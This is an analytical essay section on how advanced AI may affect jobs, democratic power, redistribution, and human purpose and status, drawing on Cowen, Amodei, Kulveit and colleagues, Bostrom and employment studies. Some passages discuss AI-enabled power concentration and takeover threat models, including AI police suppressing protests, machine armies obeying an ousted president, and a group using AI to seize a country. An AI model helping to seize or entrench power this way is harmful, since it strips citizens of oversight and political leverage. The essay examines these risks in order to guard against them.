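Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, told a conference that AI "will not bring mass unemployment" but will change most jobs, according to *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He thinks government, higher education, healthcare and nonprofits, which make up 40–50% of the American economy, will adapt very slowly. He therefore expects AI to raise annual growth from 2% to 2.5%, and dismisses forecasts of 20% or 40%. He thinks the people most at risk are the lawyers,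 consultants and finance partners who spent decades collecting elite credentials. They would lose status, and he says people who lose status suffer more psychologically than those who gain it.

This is close to the claim that adjustment is the hardest problem, but Cowen is comparing adjustment with unemployment, not with unsafe AI. He and Amodei also disagree about how long slow institutions can protect jobs. Amodei's answer to this kind of argument is that startups will displace slow companies. That seems plausible for a consulting firm, but less so for a city government, which has no competitors in the same city. Cowen could therefore be right for a decade or two without refuting the wage ceiling, which applies once AI can do the work and employers can use it. Full employment wouldn't refute it either, since everyone in the imaginary town had a job.

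### The job market in 2026

The evidence so far that AI is displacing workers is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and finds no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy. However, employment of workers aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less-exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

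A gap like this can open because firms hire fewer beginners or because jobs elsewhere grow faster, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. An earlier version of the study reported a 16% relative decline, but it used a different headline measure, so the two numbers can't be compared to work out how much the gap has grown.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think it's premature to blame AI for the fall in early-career hiring. Jobs that people can do from home also tend to be jobs that AI can help with, so an apparent effect of AI might be an effect of remote work. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million online job adverts in the US, UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Exposure to AI predicts a fall in early-career hiring when they look at it alone. When they estimate both effects together, the remote-work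 effect remains, but the AI effect shrinks sharply and is often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The timing supports them. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Iscenko and Millet (2026) also reject the AI explanation, and their data show that job adverts in AI-exposed occupations were already declining in 2022. According to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young job seekers* (2026), economist Joshua Mask finds that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earn less than those in other occupations, but he finds no consistent negative effect of AI exposure on pay.

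Hiring was already falling before ChatGPT existed, so AI probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but it may explain some of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap has widened steadily since August 2025, long after the shift to remote work, and Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work also overlap so much that it's hard for any statistical method to separate them cleanly. The two causes might work together. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work broke junior office jobs into routine digital tasks, which made them easier to hand to AI.

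Unemployment figures show even less sign of a crisis. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag that found unemployment rose less among workers in occupations more exposed to AI, though their survey was too small to support firm conclusions about narrow age groups. According to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, the data fit either a normal technological transition or the early stages of something far more disruptive.

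It's hard to see how present-day data could decide between these. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, wages rise a little before they collapse. In the early years, nothing in the job market would look alarming, just as nothing would in an economy where wages were going to rise forever. The 2026 evidence counts against the idea that AI has already caused mass unemployment, but it's weak evidence about what fully capable AI would do.

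### From wages to power

Low wages would matter much less if people could vote themselves a share of the owners' income. Amodei worries that they might lose this power. He argues that democracy ultimately relies on the economy needing the population as a whole, and that if people lose this leverage, the implicit bargain behind democracy may stop working. At the same time, a few people would have more money to influence governments with. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP in his day. Elon Musk's fortune, at roughly $700 billion, is already a larger share of today's GDP, and Amodei thinks AI could create personal fortunes in the trillions.

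*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest version of this argument. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to do the work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen these systems without it.

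Companies make what workers want because workers earn money and spend it. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, and labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI does the work, income would no longer go mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. Companies would also let AI make more of the decisions about investment and suppliers, because those that insisted on human supervision would be slower and lose business to those that didn't. People might still live comfortably for a long time while the economy shifted towards other purposes, such as building ever more computing infrastructure. In a worse case, AI companies would outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities would become unaffordable.

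Culture depends on people too. A belief or custom can spread although it harms people, but if it harms them badly enough, the communities that hold it tend to fail, and it dies out with them. AI could weaken this limit by writing, choosing and spreading ideas itself, so an ideology that was terrible for people could last much longer. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder possibility, in which human culture as a whole ends up in a position like that of Indigenous cultures in North America. Indigenous artists there have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures have little influence over the states that surround them.

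States need citizens to pay taxes, staff government offices and fight wars, which has given governments a reason to educate people and grant them political rights. A government that got its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to do either. Rulers also have to worry that soldiers and police officers will refuse an order to fire on a crowd. A ruler with obedient AI police wouldn't have this worry, and the same systems might predict protests and stop them before they had any effect.

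Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these systems can flow in either direction. The state can regulate companies and voters can control the state, but companies that profit from replacing people can also spend the profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion, which lets them replace more people. This can happen without any AI disobeying, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems isn't enough.

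### The comparison with oil states

States funded by oil already show some of what the argument predicts. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live on resource rents and depend less on taxing their people's work. Kulveit and colleagues note that citizens who pay no tax tend to be less politically engaged, and that the government can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that economists have long discussed in countries with valuable minerals.

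Oil states are a helpful but inexact comparison. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still is one, so resource income doesn't automatically destroy good institutions. But Norway, like every other oil state, has always needed people to run its hospitals, offices and army. AI could give a government both the income and the workforce, so the oil states may show only a mild version of the problem.

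People can lose political power without becoming poor. Some oil monarchies, for example, are generous to their citizens because generosity is a cheap way to buy loyalty. This makes the claim that people would lose influence more convincing than the further claim that they would starve. Suppose it costs 5% of a country's output to keep everyone fed and housed. If output grew by 18% a year for thirty years and those costs stayed the same, they would fall to less than 0.04% of output. Even a fairly selfish ruling group might pay that. The calculation fails if competition for land and energy pushes the cost of living up as fast as output. Even if it holds, people could still have no way to object if the rulers changed their minds.

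### Whether people could see it coming and stop it

The best reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people with aligned AI would resist this. Everyone could have an AI adviser at least as good as the ones lobbyists use. It could read a thousand-page bill overnight and explain which clause weakens its user's rights. People would also still have votes and property, which is why pensioners in many democracies do fairly well even though most have stopped working.

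Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this, and propose developing AI delegates that can represent people's interests and keep up with an automated economy. But they don't expect awareness to be enough, because the pressures on companies, governments and culture reinforce each other. A company that refuses to replace its staff with AI loses customers, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind its rivals, even if everyone involved can see where this is leading.

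How much good advisers could help people stop the drift depends on why people would otherwise fail. If people didn't understand what was happening, advisers would fix that. If millions of people found it hard to organise, advisers would help a lot, since they could find common ground and draft proposals far more cheaply than any campaign does now. But if people had nothing to bargain with, better advice wouldn't change that, because a strike doesn't hurt an employer who doesn't need the workers.

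Votes are a better form of leverage, because a majority doesn't have to be economically useful to win an election. But an election only transfers power if the losers leave office. They usually do, partly because they accept the rules and partly because officials and soldiers would stop obeying them if they stayed. Intent alignment weakens the second reason, because an army of intent-aligned machines would obey a president who had lost an election unless somebody had arranged beforehand for it to answer to the courts as well. This can probably be done, but it's a constitutional decision that a government has to make before the machines are in charge of anything.

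The example of pensioners is also of limited reassurance, because they are protected by their ties to people who still work. Their working children expect to grow old and would resent cuts to pensions, and the economy still needs the labour of other people around them. If nobody's labour were needed, nobody would have that protection.

People who own shares in AI companies would get richer as the economy grew, but most people own few shares or none, and the value of ownership depends on courts enforcing it. Kulveit and colleagues mention Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats remained very comfortable, however, and a similarly gentle decline would reduce people's influence but would hardly be a catastrophe for them.

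Kulveit and colleagues have shown that AI could remove one of the supports of democratic government, but not that disempowerment is inevitable. It's uncertain how well the remaining supports would sustain democracy. Aligned AI would give people a good chance of preserving their power if they used it early, but they would still need political reform, because AI safety alone would not solve the problem.

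### Keeping the payments going

In the imaginary town, it would be easy to design a tax that left everyone better off, but hard to keep it once the people who received the revenue had no economic leverage.

Amodei favours progressive taxation, perhaps aimed at AI companies. He also wants companies to reassign employees where they can, and suggests that rich companies might eventually pay people long after they have stopped being useful in the traditional sense. He and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Gifts and company pay depend on the goodwill of the people who provide them, so they are a weak long-term guarantee. Amodei regards all of these measures as ways to buy time.

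He also argues that even billionaires who don't care about fairness should support a good tax, because otherwise they will "inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob". This is a good argument today because a mob can win elections, strike and riot, but it gets weaker as people lose those abilities. A billionaire who expected reliable AI police in five years might decide to wait rather than support the tax.

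The tax itself might last, since governments like revenue, but they might not keep passing the money on to people. Cash payments are especially easy to neglect, because they can fall behind the economy without the government doing anything. If a payment equal to half of today's output per person kept up with prices but not with growth, and output per person grew by 18% a year, the payment would fall, without any cut, to less than a tenth of output per person after ten years. A government could also attach conditions to the payments, such as staying away from protests. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the government for money, reversing the old relationship in which the government depended on their taxes.

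A universal payment does have one political advantage. A government that cut it would anger the whole population at once, whereas it can cut a benefit for a small group without losing many votes. The risk of losing votes protects the payment well for as long as elections work.

Shared ownership is somewhat more secure than payments set by a legislature. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns widely. If each citizen owned a share, their income would grow with the economy without a vote to raise it. Taking the shares away would require open confiscation, which courts and voters can recognise more easily than a payment that fails to keep up. Shares could also preserve some of citizens' power by giving them a say in how companies use the compute.

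If people can sell their shares, many of those who need money will sell them early and cheaply, and ownership will become concentrated again. If the state holds everything in one fund on the public's behalf, whoever controls the state will also control the fund, and the public will again depend on government payments. Several independent funds with elected trustees would be harder to take over. But all of these arrangements depend on laws, and a government that no longer needed its citizens' cooperation could change those laws.

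It may therefore be better to keep some of the leverage itself. Korinek and Suh discuss reserving some jobs, such as being a judge, for humans to support wages, and the same policy could help protect elections and property. If the law required human judges, human election officials and human approval for any use of force against citizens, a government would still need the cooperation of thousands of people who could refuse. These rules would make the state less efficient, perhaps much less so in the armed forces, where a rival state might automate everything and gain an advantage. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps unless countries agree on them together.

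Even a country that got all of this right would leave out most of the world. Suppose AI made in California replaces the staff of a call centre in Manila. The United States can tax the company's profits, but the workers have no vote there. The Philippine government can tax the company's local sales, but it has little bargaining power if the country's hospitals and banks depend on the same AI. The workers could end up with nothing even if nobody behaved badly, and a shared fund for American citizens wouldn't help them.

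Timing also makes reform politically harder. People have the most leverage now, while employers and governments need them, but unemployment hasn't spiked and economists disagree about whether AI has reduced employment even among young graduates. It's hard to win an election by promising to restructure ownership because of something that may happen in ten years. By the time the evidence is good enough to persuade everyone, the people who most need reform may have much less power to demand it.

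## Purpose and status without needed work

If the political reforms succeed, the bookkeeper who lost her job to AI will have a secure income, larger than her old salary, and her vote will still count. She may miss the job anyway. Clients used to ring her in a panic every January, her family lived on what she earned, and colleagues brought her the tax questions nobody else could answer. The new income will pay her bills but won't replace any of this.

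Besides money, she has lost purpose and status. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview about *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom describes purpose as something worthwhile that takes effort over time and draws on a person's abilities. Status is her standing in the eyes of other people. A person can have one without the other. A retired surgeon with nothing to do may still have plenty of status, while a father at home with three small children may have a great deal of purpose but not much status.

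### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom would call the bookkeeper's situation shallow redundancy. Machines do the paid work better and more cheaply than people, but she can still run to get fit, study Italian to speak it, and grow tomatoes to eat them. A few jobs might survive because some customers would want a conscious being to do them. According to Chace, who reviewed the book, Bostrom thinks people would lose these jobs too if machines became conscious.

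In deep redundancy, hobbies also lose their practical point. Bostrom imagines tiny robots that condition people's bodies during sleep, and AI-directed brain editing that gives them new skills without study. Anyone who still went for a run would need a reason other than fitness. Parenting might become unnecessary too. The Independent quotes Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligent AI could build "a perfect parent substitute", so that parents would slightly harm their child whenever they did the job themselves. A few things would be exceptions, such as a child's drawing for her parents, which no AI could improve on.

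Bostrom compares practical necessity to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them a shape. People have built their lives around thousands of demands, such as earning the rent and brushing their teeth. He wonders whether people's lives would still have any structure if all these demands disappeared, or whether people would turn into contented blobs.

Bostrom gives the nearer problem of lost jobs a chapter, so the common complaint that the book skips it is a little unfair. In that chapter he proposes a leisure culture that would teach people to enjoy and develop themselves through hobbies, the arts, sport, nature and conversation. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton, in his review, finds this persuasive and likes its historical examples. But Bostrom calls the problem of purpose after paid work "relatively superficial", and most of the book is about deep redundancy,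 which Hammerton expects many readers to see as a low priority.

The superficial problem could easily be the more painful one, because people in a deeply redundant world would have extraordinary remedies, including the ability to change their own moods. If the bookkeeper loses her job in the 2030s, she won't have those remedies, but she will have a lot of free time and neighbours who still ask what she does for a living. A leisure culture would help her, but she might be 70 before people had built one.

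### What would still be worth doing

Bostrom approaches deep redundancy by imagining a life with no value in it and seeing how much he can add. He starts with pleasure, which he admits is intellectually uninteresting but thinks might be the most important thing of all. People who dismiss it tend to picture an addict on a dirty mattress, and he suspects that many of them would change their minds if they could sample what a technologically mature civilisation could offer.

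Bostrom then adds "experience texture", meaning that the pleasure comes with something worth having in mind, such as a beautiful landscape or a deep truth. In some traditional ideas of heaven, for example, the blessed are happy because they are contemplating God. People who lived long enough might run out of interesting things to contemplate. According to Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom isn't sure whether they would run out of art, but he points out that some pleasures don't depend on novelty, so a cup of tea on someone's 200th birthday may be worth as much as one they drank a century earlier.

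Bostrom next adds activity to his picture of a solved world. People can have it whenever they like by adopting a purpose, as golfers already do. Nobody needs the ball to be in the hole, and golfers could carry it there by hand, but their goal is to get it there using only a golf club. People in a solved world could likewise adopt goals that limit the permitted means. AI could carry them to the top of a mountain, just as a helicopter can now, but that wouldn't count as climbing it.

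Some people will feel that these purposes are fake because the golfer made them up. Bostrom thinks other people can supply more genuine ones. If Anna cares about Ben, and Ben wants her to do something herself, then she has a real reason to do it, and handing the task to an AI wouldn't give Ben what he wants. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom, gives the realistic example of a groom who asks a friend to speak at his wedding. If the friend lets an AI write the speech and puts no thought into it, the groom may feel let down even if the speech is excellent.

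Traditions can work the same way. A community that sent robots to perform its rituals might not be keeping the tradition alive. Bostrom thinks people already have many such reasons to act, including honouring ancestors and giving their lives a beautiful shape, but that more urgent reasons obscure them. He expects them to become more important once the urgent ones have gone.

### Doubts about the solved world

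Astral Codex Ten's reviewer isn't convinced that sport would survive. Suppose scientists understood genes and training so well that a computer could tell every weightlifter exactly how much she could lift in two years. The few people with the best genes would compete on how closely they followed the perfect training plan, and one of them might lose the gold medal by missing a training session to attend her mother's funeral. If people had robot bodies instead, the winner might be whoever had bought the best one. Religion has a similar problem. If a superintelligence worked out which religion was true and how each act of worship counted, going to church might feel like an administrative duty.

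These objections are stronger against elite competition and blind faith than against ordinary games and rituals. Most people who run marathons know they won't win and could predict their finishing time fairly well. They enjoy it anyway, partly because their friends are running too. Most of Bostrom's list requires neither excellence nor suspense.

A deeper disagreement is whether enjoying these things would be enough. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value, which would be impossible if human effort made no difference. Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate the good, and offers his own theory of meaning, on which this can be enough. Hammerton thinks the theory is plausible, but complains that Bostrom doesn't defend it against its rivals or explain how much extra pleasure would make up for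 a lack of meaning.

Bostrom illustrates the worry with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer has rewired his mind so that carving chair legs thrills him, and he has carved hundreds of thousands of them. He is never bored, but Chace reports that Bostrom still considers Peer's life boring.

Peer's life may be bad, but it would be odd to call it a failure of social adjustment, since he has adjusted completely. If a whole society lived like Peer and was wrong to be satisfied, its mistake would be about what makes a life good. That would support the view that the hardest remaining problem is moral error rather than purpose.

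In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects instead that Bostrom has asked what would satisfy someone much like himself, a modern Western academic. Bostrom's book has little to offer people who want honour, conquest or countless descendants. Hanson also thinks people like us are unlikely to stay rich, peaceful and in control for very long, and he expects values to change at least as much as technology does. If values can change that much, Bostrom's list is less reliable as a forecast, but the case for despair is also weaker, because people who grow up in a world without jobs may care about needed work as little as most people now care about conquest.

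### Being the best and being needed

Amodei thinks people can find purpose over very long periods in stories and projects that they love. He is surely right that purpose doesn't depend on being the best in the world, since hardly anyone is the best at anything even now. Most cooks, for example, already aren't the best, and that won't change for them when AI overtakes every human cook.

But the bookkeeper wasn't the best in the world either. Her job mattered to her because her clients needed someone to do their books, and she did them. A person can be fairly mediocre and still be needed, as most parents and employees are. AI that does everything better and more cheaply threatens that need much more directly than it threatens anyone's claim to be the best.

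Amodei recommends breaking the link between economic value and self-worth, but this is harder than it sounds because other people help maintain the link. The bookkeeper could decide tomorrow that her worth has nothing to do with her earnings, but her brother-in-law might go on judging her by them. Amodei does call this a transition that society has to make, so he isn't asking only individuals to change. Even if the problem is "a matter of attitude", several billion people would have to change theirs.

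People still play the board game Go professionally, even though machines play it better. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one. Players now train with programs far stronger than themselves, and fans still watch people play each other. Minkyu Shin and colleagues compared millions of professional moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that players made better decisions and tried new moves more often after superhuman programs appeared.

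Lee retired in 2019. One reason he gave was that even if he became the top player, there would be an entity that nobody could defeat. He had come closer than almost anyone to being the best in the world, so he had much more to lose from AlphaGo than most professionals did. They still have opponents to beat, prizes to win and an audience that wants to watch humans play.

So Go supports Amodei's point about being the best, but it is much weaker evidence about being needed, because audiences still need the professionals. Amateurs are a closer match for people whose work isn't needed. Millions of them play although nobody pays them and thousands of people, as well as machines, could beat them. Evidently, Go has always been worth playing for its own sake. But many amateurs play in the evening after a day's work, and the game might not be enough to fill their lives if they had no work.

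### Too much meaning

In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk he gave at Google DeepMind in July, Tyler Cowen (2026) predicts "a surfeit of meaning" for quite a long time. He thinks people will have to rebuild nearly every human institution, and that this will exhaust them. In his view, most discussions of this subject have the problem backwards because they picture idle people looking for pastimes, which he thinks might happen in the very distant future.

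Part of Cowen's argument is that AI will eventually let people work less but for now raises the reward for working hard. An 18-year-old who learns to use it well may end up leading her field, while one who waits until she is 23 will start five years behind. He says this applies even to horse and dog trainers. At 64, he is working harder than before because of AI, and he predicts that he will never see the extra leisure unless AI greatly extends his life.

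Cowen expects people to work intensely for years and then have a long period of leisure. Economists usually expect people to spread good things out over time, as they do when they eat several moderate meals a day rather than one enormous one. Cowen thinks the shift to this work-then-leisure pattern has already begun. Keynes predicted a 15-hour week, but people took much of their extra leisure as a longer retirement.

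Cowen also expects plenty of new jobs. People might gather data that AI systems don't yet have, take part in medical experiments, or go abroad to help other countries adopt AI on their own terms. He thinks people will still care who made some things. Even if a machine could write a love song, for example, fans would want to hear Taylor Swift sing about her own marriage.

This is a useful correction to the image of idle people with flutes, but Cowen treats being busy and having a purpose as the same thing. A man who retrains three times in six years because each new skill becomes obsolete has had plenty of drama but might call it pointless. Cowen was also speaking to people at a leading AI company, who have an unusually interesting part in what is happening. A call-centre worker in Manila will live through the same events, but her only part in them may be to lose her job.

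Cowen and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to, because Cowen assumes that many jobs will still require humans, while Bostrom asks about a world in which none do. Cowen could be right about the next thirty years, but his argument doesn't show that people would have anything to do afterwards. It does suggest that a shortage of purpose would develop gradually and unevenly, with some people overworked while others had nothing to do.

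### Losing status

Cowen is more worried about status. The people who stand to lose it are elite professionals he calls rule-followers, who come from good families, go to the right universities and play by the system's rules. Many in London earn between £1.5 million and £2 million a year. He thinks two thirds of rule-followers are "toast" over the next 20 to 25 years, because people who are obsessed with AI will outcompete them. They won't starve, but he jokes that the American ones will move to Houston to be middle managers at an energy company, earning $300,000 instead of $1.5 million, and will find this horrible.

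The example of someone earning $300,000 a year shows how status differs from income. Lichtenberg reports Cowen's view that losing status hurts more than losing income, especially for professionals who have built their identity on mastering something that AI can now do cheaply.

If he is also right that people who fall suffer more than people who rise gain, a reshuffle can do harm even when the average rank stays the same. Suppose a lawyer falls from 10th place to 60th in a ranking of 100 people, and the 50 people she drops below each move up one place. The places gained equal the places lost. But if losing a place hurts twice as much as gaining one pleases, her loss counts for 100 and everyone else's gains add up to only 50. She also knows she has fallen, while someone who has moved from 43rd to 42nd may not notice the change.

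The factor of two is invented, and Cowen offers his claim about suffering as an observation, without a study behind it. But the claim is plausible, and if true, it would have political consequences. The rule-followers raise money for political parties and influence governments, so they are well placed to turn their unhappiness into a backlash. Cowen thinks that most Americans will find a world with less emphasis on intellectual credentials "more normal, maybe happier". Charisma and being good with people would count for more.

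AI can't make status abundant in the way it might make food or medicine abundant. Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the longest yacht. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first needs a longer one, and no amount of economic growth will satisfy them both.

However, a society can have more than one ranking. The best tenor in a village choir needn't care who has the longest yacht, or even who sings best in the next village. If people divided their attention among thousands of small groups, many more people could be important to somebody. This would suit the bookkeeper, who never had high status and mainly wants respect from people she knows, but it wouldn't do much for the lawyer, who used to be admired by strangers.

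The pain of losing status should also fade over generations, because people born after the legal profession lost its prestige won't feel that they have lost it. Cowen's problem is therefore mostly one of transition, though a 25-year transition would last most of a career.

### What jobs provide besides pay

The best-known study of mass unemployment took place in the early 1930s in Marienthal, an Austrian factory town. The factory had closed in the Depression, and in most families nobody had a job. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that people did less with their free time than they had when they were working. They borrowed fewer library books, although they had all day to read. One woman said she longed to return to the factory, and not only for the money, because stuck at home "one isn't really alive".

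Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job gives people a structure for the day, contact with others outside the family, a part in a shared purpose, and a status and identity, and that it keeps them active. People don't usually take a job for these reasons, so they may not realise what they will miss without one.

The people of Marienthal had also become very poor, so their case doesn't show how much of their misery came from losing work and how much from losing wages. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues separated the two effects in an experiment with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh (*The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, 2022). The refugees had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar, and Bangladeshi law barred them from formal employment. Only 11% of the sample had worked in the previous month.

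Hussam and colleagues randomly assigned 745 adults, by neighbourhood, to one of three groups for eight weeks. People in the work group spent about two and a half hours a day, three days a week on average, recording what their neighbours were doing. They earned 450 taka a week, or about $5.30. Everyone in the study also answered a five-minute weekly survey, for which the cash group was paid 450 taka and the control group 50. Since the work and cash groups had almost identical incomes, any difference between them should come from the work.

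The work made a large difference. Hussam and colleagues combined seven measures, including depression, stress and self-worth, into one index of well-being. Compared with the control group, work raised the index by 0.21, while cash alone raised it by 0.06, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations in the work group, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the group to ahead of 59% of it. A year-long counselling programme for Rohingya mothers had reduced depression by 0.15. The workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, though the job required neither skill. Cash alone did improve satisfaction with life, as work did.

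After the eight weeks, Hussam and colleagues unexpectedly offered the workers one more week and asked what pay they would accept. About 70% were willing to work for nothing. Most of those people still chose unpaid work when the alternative was 200 taka for a short survey, about equal to the average refugee's savings. (The paper's summary gives the share who would give up cash to work for free as 66%, but its detailed results imply about 55%.) Unlike answering a questionnaire about mood, this choice meant giving up money, so it's good evidence that they valued the work itself.

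### Why the work helped

The experiment also gives some hints about which items on Jahoda's list matter most.

| What a job might provide | What Hussam and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Structure | Giving some workers a calendar of their working days in advance made no difference |
| Contact with others | About half an extra conversation a day compared with cash, too little to distinguish from chance |
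| Activity | No clear difference from the cash group in how people spent their time, and the idlest people gained no more than others |
| A shared purpose | Little sign that helping the community explained the benefit |
| Status | Workers ranked their own value to their family 0.17 standard deviations higher than the cash group did |

None of these results is conclusive, because every worker had some structure, with or without the calendar, and people are bad at remembering how they spent the previous day. But the pattern suggests that status within the family matters. Men ranked themselves higher in the family when they worked and lower when they received cash alone, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases. In a community that expects men to be breadwinners, a man may see cash without work as proof that he isn't providing for his family.

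This should worry anyone who hopes that a universal payment will solve the problem, but it is also mildly encouraging. If the benefit came from being valuable to one's family, a job is only one way to get it. A grandfather who collects the children from school is also valuable to his family, though he could lose that role if a machine did it better. A benefit that came from the structure of an eight-hour day would be much harder to provide without employment.

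Working itself also seems to matter. Workers' well-being was about 0.1 standard deviations lower for each day since they had last worked, so a government couldn't get the same result by paying people and calling them employees. However, six weeks after the experiment ended, former workers still reported somewhat better well-being than the control group.

### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

Researchers studied Marienthal again from October 2020, when the public employment service there began offering a job to everyone who was long-term unemployed. Kasy and Lehner (2022) describe the offer as voluntary, with no penalty for refusing. People could take a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or join a new social enterprise that did childcare, gardening, renovation and carpentry. Some participants designed their own projects. The scheme ran until April 2024 and, according to Lehner (2023),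 cost just under €30,000 per participant per year.

In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) matched similar participants in pairs and randomly chose which member of each pair would start first. They also compared the town with similar towns. The scheme greatly reduced long-term unemployment without putting other people out of work. It improved participants' economic and non-economic well-being, but had no effect on their physical health.

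Participants got both work and better finances, so this evaluation can't separate the effects of the two as the refugee experiment did. Kasy and Lehner's most interesting finding is that future participants had higher well-being, status and social inclusion than similar people in other towns even before they started work. Structured days and new colleagues can't explain this. Perhaps they were relieved to know that a job was coming, or felt that the town hadn't given up on them. The promise of a job might therefore do some good before the job starts, though people would presumably stop believing the promise if no job ever came.

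The scheme also shows that a public body can create jobs that people are glad to have when ordinary employers don't want to hire them. But the participants did work that was needed, such as weeding gardens and looking after children. In a town where robots did this work better and for free, the participants would know that the scheme existed for their own benefit. Similarly, the refugees believed that their records would help aid organisations provide better services. We can't tell from either study whether people would still benefit if they knew that nobody needed their work.

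### Money without losing work

Other studies have looked at people who get money and can keep their jobs. OpenResearch, an American nonprofit, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. The people who got the larger payment worked an hour or two less a week on average. They were less stressed and their mental health improved at first, but these benefits had faded by the second year.

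Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw and found that winning a large prize left people more satisfied with their lives for at least a decade. Winning had less effect on their day-to-day happiness and mental health. In related research, Swedish winners cut back on work only modestly.

So money doesn't seem to ruin people in the way some critics of universal payments fear. Most of the prizes were too small to replace a lifetime's wages, though, so the winners may have kept working because they needed the income, not because they loved their jobs. A more basic problem is that a lottery winner who misses the office can go back to it. The bookkeeper can't, so the winners' experience doesn't tell us much about people who have no choice about leaving work.

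### When nobody is needed

There is some evidence that unemployment still causes suffering when most people share it. In the refugee camp and in Marienthal in the 1930s, most people's neighbours were also out of work, and the people there suffered anyway. The lottery winners and the Americans who received monthly cash are less informative on this point, because most people around them still worked.

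But they were poor, and they had grown up expecting to work. A Rohingya man who felt like a burden was judging himself by a standard he had learned when men could still be breadwinners, and he kept that standard even though his neighbours were unemployed too. The standard might change if nobody's father or grandfather had ever had a job, but studies of people who once expected to work can't settle whether it would.

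Idle aristocrats suggest that people can do without needed work when they have a great deal of status. Astral Codex Ten describes a stereotypical one who reads the paper, walks his dog, plays games and goes to bed, and who is probably pretty happy. Whole families lived like this for generations without feeling ashamed of it. But they visibly ranked above their servants and tenants. In a world where nobody worked, most people would have to manage with an ordinary amount of status.

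Loss of purpose may be a less serious problem than loss of political power, because people who still controlled their society could respond if they were miserable without work. They could reserve more jobs for humans, as some economists have suggested for judges and priests, or set up places where people grow their own food and live without help from AI. These remedies might be clumsy, and a few decades of widespread depression would be terrible. But people who kept enough power could keep trying until something worked.

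## Which remaining problems safe AI could solve for us

The best argument for putting safety first is that trustworthy AI could solve everything else. An obedient AI that was better than any economist, diplomat or philosopher could tell people how to share out income, keep their rulers accountable and live well without jobs. If developers fail to make AI safe, nobody will get to use earlier work on these problems. So it seems people should concentrate on safety now and delegate the other problems to future AI systems.

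Amodei thinks AI will eventually be able to do everything, and hopes that by then it can help people restructure markets to work for everyone and head off later problems, such as a loss of purpose. But he has in mind an AI that people can trust not to kill them, that isn't the tool of an oppressive government, and that is genuinely working on their behalf. The first condition is a matter of safety, and the second is at least partly a matter of politics. If "their behalf" means everyone's and not just the owner's, the third assumes something close to strong alignment. His hope therefore depends on people having already solved some of the problems they would like to delegate to AI.

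### When waiting makes sense

We should clearly leave some problems to AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of drug discovery. If AI will soon find promising drugs far faster than chemists can, having chemists search more today only helps patients who fall ill before then.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would be a mistake to leave every problem for AI to solve, because some will arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a country. A later superintelligence could work out how to restore the balance of power, but the group would control it. They expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because AI can seize power more easily with the help of people who already have some.

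Other problems will arise late, but people have to start on them early. A treaty can take years to negotiate, and a first draft from a superintelligent AI might not speed up the negotiations much. Early rules can also last a long time. The last significant agreement on outer space has survived almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new ones by about 2027, and countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons.

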